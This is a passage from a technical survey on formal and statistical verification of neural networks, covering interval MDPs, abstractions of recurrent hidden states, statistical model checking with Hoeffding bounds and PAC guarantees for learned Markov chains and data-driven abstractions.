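Let q be the fixed probability of moving from M to U. The probability of staying in M is then 1/2 − q, and the path Z, M, M, U has probability

1/2 · (1/2 − q) · q.

This probability reaches its maximum of 1/32 at q = 1/4. The network takes this path on the string aaa with probability 1/8, four times that maximum. No fixed matrix can reproduce the network, because q is 0 when the network has just entered M and 1/2 one token later.

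The bounds hold if the adversary, also called nature, can choose a new distribution at every step. Adams, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2022), in *Formal Control Synthesis for Stochastic Neural Network Dynamic Models*, let the choice depend on the whole path so far. Gracia and Lahijanian let it depend on the current cluster, the action and the time step, which is enough to bound the probability of reaching a cluster.

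When nature's choice can depend on the whole path, the interval MDP covers every property of the sequence of clusters. Runs of the network that have visited the same sequence of clusters may have different hidden states, so the probability that the next cluster is B is a weighted average of p_h(B) over the states in the current cluster. This average lies between the smallest and largest values of p_h(B) in the cluster, so nature can copy the network exactly by choosing this average after each path. In the counter network, nature does this by moving from M to M with probability 1/2 after Z, M, and from M to U with probability 1/2 after M, M.

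For the plain probability of failure, a fixed matrix gives the same interval here, because q = 1/2 is the worst choice at every step and q = 0 is the best. In other models, the worst choice can depend on how many tokens remain. A slow but certain route to failure may be the worst choice with ten tokens left, but with one token left, only a direct step can reach failure.

### Lower bounds of zero

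The interval [0, 1/2] for M to U contains 0, so nature can remove the transition altogether, and then the model never fails. Over an unlimited run, the network fails with probability 1, but the model gives only the interval [0, 1]. If the lower bound for M to U were 0.01, the model would eventually fail with probability 1 under every choice of nature, and the interval would be [1, 1].

Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*, call an interval MDP stable if every possible transition has a lower probability bound above zero. They prove that a property has probability 0 or 1 in a stable model exactly when it does in an ordinary MDP with the same transitions. Models that are not stable must be analyzed as a game against nature, which needs more restrictive algorithms. They checked stable models of a drone and a spacecraft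 with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions.

They also argue that models learned from data are naturally stable, since every observed transition has a positive probability. This makes the computation easier but can make the model unsound. In the counter network, the data contain transitions from M to U, yet the network cannot make this transition from h = 1. A positive lower bound for it would falsely imply that the network can fail within two tokens.

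### Confidence intervals around counts

The bounds above cover the differences between concrete states in a cluster. A confidence interval around a counted frequency looks the same in the finite model, but it covers only the sampling error in the average over those states.

Take fair-coin runs that each continue to failure, for which the counted probability of M to U converges to 1/6. Treating the visits as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about [0.137, 0.196] after 600 visits and [0.164, 0.170] after 60,000. The true values are 0 for h = 1 and 1/2 for h = 2, and neither interval contains either of them. Suppose that we put these intervals into an interval MDP and keep the probability of M to Z at 1/2:

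| Transition bounds for M to U | Failure within 3 tokens |
|---|---|
| 600 visits | [0.127, 0.177] |
| 60,000 visits | [0.150, 0.155] |
| All hidden states in M | [0, 0.375] |
| Network | 0.125 |

With more data, the interval narrows around 0.153, the counted chain's wrong answer. The intervals from the counts are much narrower than [0, 0.375], but only [0, 0.375] contains the true value.

A confidence interval is appropriate when the cluster contains only one concrete state, or when something else bounds the differences within the cluster. The constructions from sampled data described below combine the two kinds of error.

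### Changing the token distribution

The bounds cover every hidden state in a cluster, but only for the token distribution used to compute them. If token a has probability 0.9, the network fails within three tokens with probability 0.729, which is outside [0, 0.375]. Recomputing the bounds with the new distribution gives [0, 0.891].

The intervals can also represent an uncertain token distribution. Suppose the probability of a is between 0.4 and 0.6. With the clusters Z, M and U, the interval for failure within three tokens is [0, 0.504]. Splitting M narrows it to [0.064, 0.216], whose ends are the exact values 0.4³ and 0.6³. The remaining width comes entirely from the uncertainty in the probability of a. Because nature can choose a new probability at every step, the result also covers a source whose bias drifts or depends on earlier tokens, as long as the probability of a stays between 0.4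 and 0.6.

The result does not cover the source that sends its tokens in pairs, because the probability of a is 0 or 1 at the second token of each pair. That source's failure probability of 1/4 is above the upper bound of 0.216.

If nothing is known about the source, the probability of a can be anything from 0 to 1. Every transition that depends on the token then gets the interval [0, 1], and the interval MDP becomes a nondeterministic abstraction. For the four-state model, this gives a failure probability of 0 for two tokens and an interval of [0, 1] for three.

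The same happens if the tokens are actions that an opponent chooses. Under token a, the probability of moving from M to U is 0 from h = 1 and 1 from h = 2, so its interval is [0, 1]. The worst-case probability within three tokens is 1, which is correct, whereas the counted model with actions gave 5/9.

### Neural networks that model a physical system

Adams and colleagues built interval MDPs for networks that predict how a physical system moves. The system has a state x of a few numbers, such as a car's position and orientation, and follows

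x' = f_a(x) + v.

Here f_a is a trained feed-forward network for action a, and v is normally distributed noise with known variances. This resembles the recurrent pattern h' = f(h, x) because the network's output becomes its next input. However, the state consists of measurable quantities rather than hidden units, and the randomness comes from noise rather than tokens.

The method first changes the coordinates so that the noise is independent and equally strong in every direction, then divides the state space into boxes. For each box, linear bounds on the network enclose all its possible outputs before the noise is added. The probability of landing in a target box is largest when the output is as close as possible to the centre of that box, and smallest when it is as far away as possible. Finding these two extremes therefore only requires evaluating a formula at a few points.

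In one dimension, suppose the output lies in [0, 1], the noise has standard deviation 1, and the target is [1, 2]. The probability of landing in the target is 0.341 for an output of 1 and 0.136 for an output of 0, so the interval is [0.136, 0.341]. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the interval is [0, 0.5]. Stronger noise makes the intervals narrower because it reduces the differences between the transition probabilities of states in the same cell.

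Tokens don't help in this way, because each token moves the hidden state to a single point. When a small change in h moves that point across the boundary of D, p_h(D) jumps by the token's whole probability. In a recurrent network, a cell whose image under a token overlaps two cells therefore keeps a wide interval unless the analyst splits the cell.

Adams and colleagues prove that the probability of satisfying a property lies between the bounds from the interval MDP. They then refine the cells that contribute most to the uncertainty. Their score for a cell multiplies the gap between its two results by the total width of the intervals on the transitions into it. The experiments ran on a laptop:

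| System | Numbers in the state | Network | Final cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark in the plane | 2 | 3 layers of 20 units | 1,500 | 65 seconds |
| Car overtaking an obstacle | 3 | 4 layers of 50 units | about 10,000 | 36 minutes |
| Larger benchmark | 5 | 5 layers of 100 units | about 15,000 | 2 hours |

For the car, a uniform grid as fine as the smallest final cells would have had about five times as many cells. Adams and colleagues show the results as maps instead of average widths. They sort the starting cells into those with a success probability of at least 0.95, those with a lower probability and those still undecided. In the largest system, many starting states almost always or almost never succeed.

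These guarantees apply to the network, not to the real car, whose movements the network only approximates. Adams and colleagues leave recurrent networks to future work. The main obstacle is the number of axes. Their cells divide the state space, so the hundreds of units inside the network add no axes. In a recurrent network the hidden units are the state, so 100 units require 100 axes, and even two intervals per axis give about 10^30 cells.

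### Neural networks that choose actions

A policy is a network that chooses an action from the current state of a system. Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that always choose the same action in a given state, controlling equipment that sometimes fails. In their experiments, the equipment carries out each action twice with probability 0.2. Their tool, MOSAIC, splits each region of states until the policy chooses one action throughout each part.

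MOSAIC needs no intervals because the fault probabilities are known exactly. It builds an ordinary MDP in which each part of a region is a separate choice, and the model checker picks the worst one. For the cluster M in the counter network, this would give one choice for h = 1, which leads to Z or M, and one for h = 2, which leads to Z or U. The worst case within three tokens is again 0.375.

The experiments used policies with three layers of 64 units that balance a pole, either on a pivot or on a moving cart. Both analyses covered 7 time steps. The pivot model had up to 160,000 states, which grew to 225,000 after 50 refinement steps, and the cart model had up to 75,000. The analyses took about 50 and 30 minutes, respectively. Refinement found additional starting regions with a failure probability of exactly zero.

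Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to stochastic policies, which score each action, turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax and sample an action. These probabilities vary within a region, so the abstraction is an interval MDP.

This is similar to how a language model writes text, with the action in place of the token and the system's response in place of the update f(h, x). However, the policies in these experiments are not sequence models, because they receive the full state of the system at every step and store nothing between steps.

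The method works as follows:

1. Start from a region that contains all the initial states.
2. Compute the highest and lowest score of each action in the region by solving optimisation problems with linear constraints and integer variables. An action is most probable when its own score is at its maximum and the others are at their minimum, so the scores give bounds on its probability.
3. If the bounds for some action are too far apart, split the region and repeat.
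4. For each part and action, enclose all possible next states in a new region, and continue from there until the time limit.

To decide where to split, the tool samples 1,000 states in the region and looks for a cut that separates high from low probabilities. The samples affect only how good the cut is, because the optimisation provides the final bounds. To save time, the tool can also merge a new region into an earlier one that contains it.

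The regions can be rectangles or octagons, which also bound the sums and differences of two variables. The policies have two layers of 32 or 64 units. The "spread" is the largest permitted difference between the upper and lower probability of an action within a region:

| System | Steps | Shape | Spread | Merging | States | Upper bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 7,796 | 0.63 | 30 |
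| Bouncing ball | 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 23,337 | 0.006 | 91 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 6,273 | 0 | 33 |
| Cruise control | 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 3,776 | 0.62 | 29 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.5 | yes | 3,063 | 0.12 | 30 |
| Cruise control | 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 |
| Pendulum | 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 14,726 | 0.057 | 71 |

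The analysis with octagons proves that the ball policy never fails within 20 steps, so the bound of 0.63 from the rectangles comes entirely from the abstraction. For cruise control, the bounds range from 0.031 to 0.62. A large upper bound is therefore not evidence that a policy is unsafe.

Bacci and Parker obtain only upper bounds. A region counts as failed if any state in it is a failure state, which is safe for an upper bound but would make a lower bound too high. The horizons are also short, and most runs in the table cover about the longest one the tool could handle within three hours.

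The bounds on softmax probabilities also apply directly to a network that generates its own input. Suppose an analyst wants to prove that a language model writes a forbidden token with probability below 1% over 1,000 tokens. The analyst can do this by showing that the token's probability is at most 0.00001 in every reachable state, which holds if its score is always at least about 11.5 below the highest score. The rest of the method transfers less well, because the policies here choose between two or three actions and depend on a few variables, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens.

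### Keeping the token in the model

Separate bounds for each successor cluster lose information about how the probabilities depend on each other. Gracia and Lahijanian illustrate this with a system whose noise falls into one of five regions, each with probability 1/5. From the current cell, the first noise region leads into cell 1 or 2, the second into cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6. Every lower bound is 0 because no noise region is certain to lead into a particular cell. The upper bounds are 1/5 for cells 1 and 6 and 2/5 for the others.

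Suppose cells 5 and 6 are unsafe. The interval MDP allows any total probability of entering them between 0 and 3/5. But the fifth noise region always leads into one of the two, and the first three never do, so the true probability is between 1/5 and 2/5.

Gracia and Lahijanian keep this information in a set-valued MDP. In this model, a noise region is first drawn with its known probability, and nature then chooses one of the cells that the region can lead to. They prove that, for the same cells and noise regions, this model never gives wider results than an interval MDP, even one with additional bounds on groups of cells.

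The construction suits recurrent networks with a known token distribution, because each token can serve as a noise region. If p(x) is the probability of token x, the upper bound becomes

V_(k+1)(C) = Σ p(x) · max V_k(D),

where the maximum is over the clusters D that token x can lead to from C. This combines the edges of a nondeterministic abstraction, listed separately for each token, with the token probabilities. When the distribution changes, the analyst only has to replace p(x) and does not need to analyse the network again. For the counter network, the result is the same as before, because token a leads from M to M or U and token b leads only to Z.

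Gracia and Lahijanian compared the models on a simple vehicle and on a building with several heated rooms. The gap in the table is the average difference between the upper and lower probability of success:

| System | Cells | Gap, interval MDP | Gap, set-valued MDP | Minutes, interval MDP | Minutes, set-valued MDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 16.9 | 4.5 |
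| Vehicle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 6.8 | 24.4 |
| Four rooms | 20,737 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 1.1 | 6.8 |

The times include computing the bounds and the controller but not constructing the model. The set-valued model gave tighter bounds in every comparison but was slower on the larger systems. None of these systems contains a neural network, and all have at most four variables. With three variables, even the set-valued model leaves an average gap of 0.26.

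### Interval MDPs from sampled transitions

The constructions so far need a formula for the system. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool for systems that the analyst can only simulate. The tool needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state and a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that under the same noise, two states a distance r apart move to successors at most L · r apart.

The counter network shows why the constant helps. Its hidden states satisfy the condition with L = 1, since both tokens add the same number to every state and ReLU never increases a distance. Suppose that the analyst samples transitions only from h = 1. Token a leads to 2 and token b to 0. The other state in M is 1 away from h = 1, so its successors must lie within 1 of these, between 1 and 3 for token a and between 0 and 1 for token b. Token a may therefore lead to M or U, and token b to Z or M. With unlimited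 samples, the bounds from M are

- [0, 1/2] for Z,
- [0, 1] for M,
- [0, 1/2] for U.

The upper bound on the probability of failure within three tokens is then 0.5, compared with 0.375 from the exact bounds. This looser bound is still sound, even though the data contain no transition from h = 2.

Counts from finitely many samples also have sampling error. *DARSY* uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are confidence intervals for a frequency, valid for any sample size. If a transition never occurs in 300 samples, its 95% interval goes from 0 to about 1.2%, whereas a chain estimated directly from the counts would set the probability to zero. The confidence has to hold for all transitions together. With 1,000 transitions, one way to keep it at 95% overall is to allow each interval an error probability of only 0.00005, which raises the upper end to about 3.5%.

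The resulting guarantee is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that the bounds contain the true probability with a chosen level of confidence. The bounds can still be wrong if the sample is unrepresentative. An interval MDP derived from the network's formula does not carry this risk.

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, 2026) reduces the number of probabilities to estimate by treating each state coordinate separately. With four coordinates divided into ten intervals each, it estimates 40 probabilities instead of one for each of the 10,000 possible next cells. On benchmarks with up to four dimensions, the method raised the guaranteed success probability by up to 25 percentage points over an existing interval MDP method and used up to 23 times less memory.

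The method assumes that the coordinates of the next state are independent given the current state, and that the analyst knows a Lipschitz bound for each coordinate. The first assumption fails for a typical recurrent network because the same random token affects all hidden units. For example, two units that both record whether the last token was "a" are always equal.

The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes that such methods commonly require a known Lipschitz constant. If the analyst has to estimate the constant from data, the guarantee also depends on that estimate. This is less of a problem for a recurrent network with known weights. In the simplest recurrent cell, the largest factor by which the matrix W stretches any vector is a valid constant, because ReLU does not increase distances. It is also easy to start such a network from any hidden vector.

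A network that draws its own tokens is harder to handle because the combined step of drawing a token and updating the state has no Lipschitz constant. Suppose the network writes the token a whenever a random number u is below g(h). Two hidden states can be arbitrarily close and still have values of g on either side of u, so they receive different tokens and their successors can be far apart. The analyst can avoid this by bounding g(h) over the cell, as Bacci and Parker do for actions, and applying the Lipschitz constant to the update for each token separately.

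## Sampling guarantees that need no Markov assumption

The tools that build interval MDPs from samples need extra knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant, because their bounds must cover hidden states that were never sampled. An analyst who wants only one failure probability can skip the finite model and use statistical model checking, which runs the real network many times on inputs drawn from the input model, checks each complete run against the property, and takes the share of failing runs as the estimate. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016) suggest in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* that the method's biggest advantage may be needing no model of the system.

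### How many runs an estimate needs

Give a run the value 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the true failure probability and p̂ the average over n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent values between 0 and 1, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²).

If that chance may be at most δ, solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) = ln 40 is about 3.689, so n = 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, would require 50,000.

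Fewer runs are enough if none of them fails. A network with failure probability p passes n independent runs with probability (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.001, this drops below 5% at n = 2,995, so about 3,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.1%.

| ε | Runs for an estimate within ±ε | Clean runs for an upper bound of ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299 |
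| 0.001 | 1,844,440 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | about 184 million | 29,956 |

The counter network fails within 10 tokens with probability 0.508. An estimate from 18,445 runs will typically give an interval of about 0.498 to 0.518, which is too wide to decide whether the failure probability is at most 0.5. About 121,000 runs are enough to decide this with 95% confidence.

Large networks make each run slow. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) applies the statistical model checker MultiVeStA to a simulation in which a language model controls one of the agents. The paper estimates the average share of "happy" agents at each of 60 steps, with a 95% confidence interval no wider than 0.1. Twenty runs were enough because the results hardly varied; Hoeffding's formula, which allows for the largest possible variance, would require 738. The 20 runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds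 for the simulation without the language model. At the slower speed, 18,445 runs would take 95 days. Twenty runs are also far too few for a safety claim, since 20 runs without a failure only show that the failure probability is below 14%.

### Why clusters and lumpability do not matter

Neither calculation uses the hidden state. The analyst checks each run on the network itself and never merges states, so there is sampling error but no abstraction error. The tokens within a run may depend on each other in any way. For example, 18,445 runs are also enough for the source that sends its tokens in pairs, which the four-state model gets wrong unless the analyst adds the source's memory. The calculations also apply unchanged to transformers, even though a transformer's state is its whole context.

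The runs must still be independent, which is easy to get wrong with language models. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* notes that repeated runs of an agent can share a prompt template, a cache or the difficulty of the task. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the rest. Running it once on each of 1,000 random tasks gives 1,000 independent observations, but running it 100 times on each of ten random tasks gives only ten. Two runs on the same random task both succeed with probability 1/2, whereas two independent runs would both succeed with probability 1/4. The paper proves that such shared conditions can only raise the probability that all repeated runs succeed above its value under independence, and it suggests using the difference to test for them.

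### What random runs cannot show

Every run has to stop at some point, and a run that has not failed by then may still fail later. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) bounds this truncation error separately for Markov chains. It cuts each run at a length T that keeps the truncation error below ε and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the sampling error by ε, so the estimate is within 2ε of the truth. In the counter network, the truncation error falls below 0.01 at 57 tokens. We can calculate this length only because we know the network's four states.

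Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, handle runs of unlimited length if the analyst knows a lower bound on the transition probabilities. The bound limits how likely sampling is to miss a possible transition. If every transition has probability at least 0.1, the chance of not seeing a particular one in 100 visits to its starting state is below 0.003%. They report reasonably precise results within minutes for many systems, where earlier methods with such guarantees would have needed longer than the age of the universe. The method works on the states of a Markov decision process, so its guarantee does not carry over to clusters.

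Showing that a failure occurs at most once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs without a failure, or 42 years of computing at the speed of the simulation above.

The estimate also applies only to the input distribution that produced the runs. If the probability of token *a* later rises from 0.5 to 0.9, an analyst who has stored the token strings can weight each old run by how much more or less probable its string has become. The weighted estimate is correct on average, unlike one made by reweighting the counts of a chain over clusters. But a string of ten a's gets a weight of 1.8^10, or about 357, and the number of runs needed under Hoeffding's inequality grows with the square of the largest weight. An error of 0.01 would take about 2.4 billion old runs, but only 18,445 new ones from the new distribution.

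Adversarial inputs are a worse problem because an opponent does not choose inputs at random. Suppose each token is chosen by a fair coin toss and a network fails on only one string of 20 tokens, which has a probability of about one in a million. Three thousand random runs will almost certainly show no failures, and the 0.1% bound they give on the failure probability is correct. But an opponent who knows the string can make the network fail every time. Ruling this out requires a bound that holds for all strings, as in a nondeterministic abstraction.

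### Whether to build a chain anyway

An analyst can reuse stored runs to estimate many properties, which weakens the argument for a counted chain that a model checker can test any number of properties on it. To estimate 1,000 properties within 0.01 and be 95% confident in all of them together, the analyst replaces δ with δ/1,000 in the formula. This raises the number of runs only from 18,445 to 52,984, provided the analyst chooses the properties before looking at the data.

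Chains are more useful for questions that can't be answered directly from the runs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* considers a developer who wants to know how a fallback tool would change an agent's success rate. The developer can change one row of the chain to get a quick prediction, and the paper recommends using such predictions to decide which changes are worth a new benchmark run. A chain also shows in which cluster runs tend to go wrong.

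A chain can also combine pieces of different runs, which helps with rare failures. If token *a* has probability 0.01, the counter network fails within three tokens once in a million runs. An analyst who can start the network from any hidden state could sample 10,000 steps from each of h = 0, 1 and 2, estimate the three probabilities of 0.01, and multiply them. The result would typically be within about 17% of the true value, and would take 30,000 steps instead of millions of runs. This works only if the chain's states are chosen correctly. If the analyst merges h = 1 and h = 2 into M and samples them equally often, the chain's failure probability is about 0.0001, a hundred times too high.

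Wang and colleagues tested whether learning pays off in practice. They used systems from the benchmark suite of the probabilistic model checker PRISM, along with randomly generated Markov chains, and compared three methods:

- AAlergia, the algorithm that Dong and colleagues applied to clustered hidden states,
- a new genetic algorithm, which tries many ways of merging states and favours small models that fit the data well,
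- direct sampling with PRISM's statistical model checker.

Each method ran for the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes, and was scored by its relative error against the exact result. The genetic algorithm was usually more accurate than AAlergia, but direct sampling was significantly more accurate than both. Learning worked well for small systems, such as random chains with 8 states, but could be far off for larger ones. In some cases its results went up and down as the data grew, so a user wouldn't know which to trust.

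In a protocol for electing a leader, the true probability of success within L rounds jumps as L increases. The learned models gave a smooth curve that was clearly wrong for L = 3, 4 and 5, while direct sampling followed the jumps. In another protocol, the relevant events were so rare that the learned models gave them probability 0, and sampling also failed. These test systems are themselves Markov chains, which favours learning. Clustering a neural model's hidden states would add abstraction error.

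Learning has a clear advantage when nobody can restart the system, because independent runs are then unavailable. Wang and colleagues studied two such cases, models of gene regulation and a water treatment plant. From one long recording, they learned models that predicted the next reading of three sensors in the plant with an average probability of at least 0.97. They note that these readings change slowly and smoothly, which makes them easy to predict. Most neural networks can be restarted at will, so this advantage rarely applies to them.

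### Guarantees for learned Markov chains

One can also prove that a learned chain is "probably approximately correct" (PAC), the type of guarantee that *DARSY* gives for interval MDPs. Suppose the analyst observes the four states of the counter network and wants the estimated probability of every property of the first ten tokens to be within 0.01 of the true one. If the estimated probabilities leaving each state have an L1 error of at most d, the error after ten tokens is at most 10 · d/2, so d can be at most 0.002. States 0, 1 and 2 each have two possible successors, so the error in each probability can be at most half of d, or 0.001.

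Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of visits needed. The 0.05 chance of error must be split among the three states, so δ = 0.05/3 and n = ln(120)/(2 · 0.001²), or about 2.4 million visits to each state. That is far more than 18,445 runs of ten tokens, but the guarantee covers all properties of ten-token runs at once, including those the analyst thinks of later.

The proof treats every visit to a state as a fresh draw from one fixed distribution, which is false for clusters. The guarantee therefore fails there, as do the confidence intervals around counted transitions, because both cover only sampling error. Wang and colleagues note that AAlergia similarly assumes that the underlying system can be modelled as a Markov chain.

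According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), ProbGuard, a recent tool for monitoring language-model agents, learns a Markov chain from an agent's recorded runs and uses PAC bounds when it warns of unsafe behaviour. The bounds are meaningful if the agent's observed state determines the probabilities of its next step. An agent violates this condition if its next action depends on something it read ten steps earlier that the state does not record.

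Some tests of the Markov assumption fail to detect violations. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of runs in which the next cluster depended on the previous two, then fitted an ordinary Markov chain to each. Comparing predicted and observed times to success rejected none of these chains, but testing whether the last two clusters predict the next one better than the last cluster alone rejected all 15. The second test also accepted all 30 chains fitted to Markov data. Matching the observed success times is therefore weak evidence that a chain's transition probabilities are right.

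### Learning possible transitions instead of probabilities

Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, learn a nondeterministic abstraction without transition probabilities. For each cell of a grid and each input, they draw M states from the cell, run the system for one step from each, and add an edge to every cell that a run reaches. They aim for a new state drawn from the same cell to follow an existing edge with probability at least 1 − μ.

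The required M comes from a short argument. Take any set of successor cells that misses more than a share μ of the possible steps. The chance that all M samples land inside it is at most (1 − μ)^M, which is below e^(−μM). With n cells there are 2^n possible sets, so the chance that any such set contains all the samples is at most 2^n · e^(−μM). With k inputs there are n·k combinations of cell and input. Dividing δ among them gives

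M ≥ (n · ln 2 + ln(n·k/δ)) / μ.

Devonport and colleagues applied this to a simulated ship with 3,375 cells, 64 inputs, μ = 0.1 and δ = 10^−6. The formula gives 23,655 samples for each pair of cell and input, or about 5 billion in total, and building the abstraction took 18 hours.

The guarantee for a whole trajectory is much weaker. If each step follows an existing edge with probability 0.9, m steps do so with probability at least 0.9^m. The ship had to reach its target within two minutes, or 24 steps of 5 seconds, and 0.9^24 is about 8%. This bound also assumes that the state at each step is distributed like the samples from its cell. Suppose someone sampled M in the counter network by drawing h = 1 with probability 0.95 and h = 2 with probability 0.05. Under token *a*, an abstraction without the edge from M to U would be right for 95% of these samples, which meets the requirement for μ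 = 0.1. But after the string *aa* the network is always at h = 2, and another *a* moves it from M to U, a transition the abstraction lacks.

Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2022), in *Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems*, solve this problem by sampling whole trajectories. The states of their finite model are the windows of ℓ clusters found in the trajectories, as in a memory-ℓ chain, but the transitions have no probabilities. One window can follow another if its first ℓ−1 clusters match the other's last ℓ−1. The model therefore contains every sampled trajectory, and the remaining question is how likely a new trajectory is to contain a window that the sample lacks.

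The answer depends on how few of the N sampled trajectories are enough to produce the same model. Call this number s. For any fixed choice of s trajectories, if more than a share ε of new ones would leave their model, the chance that the other N − s all fit is at most (1 − ε)^(N−s). There are C(N, s) ways to choose s trajectories, where C(N, s) is the binomial coefficient, and up to N possible values of s. With a total error probability of β, this gives

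ε = 1 − (β / (N · C(N, s)))^(1/(N−s)).

In one experiment by Coppola and colleagues, a trained controller steers an agent around obstacles to a target. They recorded N = 10,000 trajectories of 40 steps and used windows of length 27. The sample contained 27 distinct windows, and s = 3 trajectories were enough to cover them all. With β = 10^−12, the formula gives ε = 0.63%, and their sharper version gives 0.41%. Since every path of the finite model avoids the obstacles and reaches the target, the real agent does so within the 40 steps in at least 99.59% of runs, with near-certain confidence.

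All 10,000 trajectories satisfied this single property, so the zero-failure calculation with the same β gives a bound of 0.28% without the finite model. The benefit of the model is that its 0.41% bound covers every property readable from the sequence of labels, even those chosen after seeing the data.

Their method is for deterministic systems with a random starting point, and they leave stochastic systems to future work. But for a fixed number of tokens, the argument above needs only independent trajectories from one distribution, so it also applies to a network that reads random tokens. For example, we can sample 1,000 random ten-token runs of the counter network and use windows of three clusters. Two runs, such as one that starts with bbabaabb and one that starts with aaa, can contain all ten windows that the network can produce. If the sample includes such a pair, the formula with β =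 0.05 gives a bound of 2.3% on the probability that a new run contains a new window. The true probability is 0, and the model correctly excludes failure within two tokens because ZMU is not among the windows.

Small samples give bounds that are valid but too loose to be useful. If aab, aba and bab had been random draws, the formula with windows of two clusters would give an upper bound of 99.4% on the probability that a new three-token string leaves the model. The true probability is 12.5%, the probability of aaa.

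Coppola and colleagues also show why such a bound doesn't automatically extend to longer runs. In their example, a number between 0 and 1 halves at each step until it is at most a small threshold λ, then jumps to the upper half. Every trajectory eventually makes this jump, but a two-step trajectory from a random starting point includes it only with probability λ, so a sample of short trajectories can easily miss it. For λ = 0.01, they calculate that nine steps are enough to record every window of length two that a trajectory will ever contain. With 10,000 such recordings, the bound of 0.35% holds for runs of any length. To extend the guarantee this way, the analyst must know in advance how long a new behaviour can take to appear.
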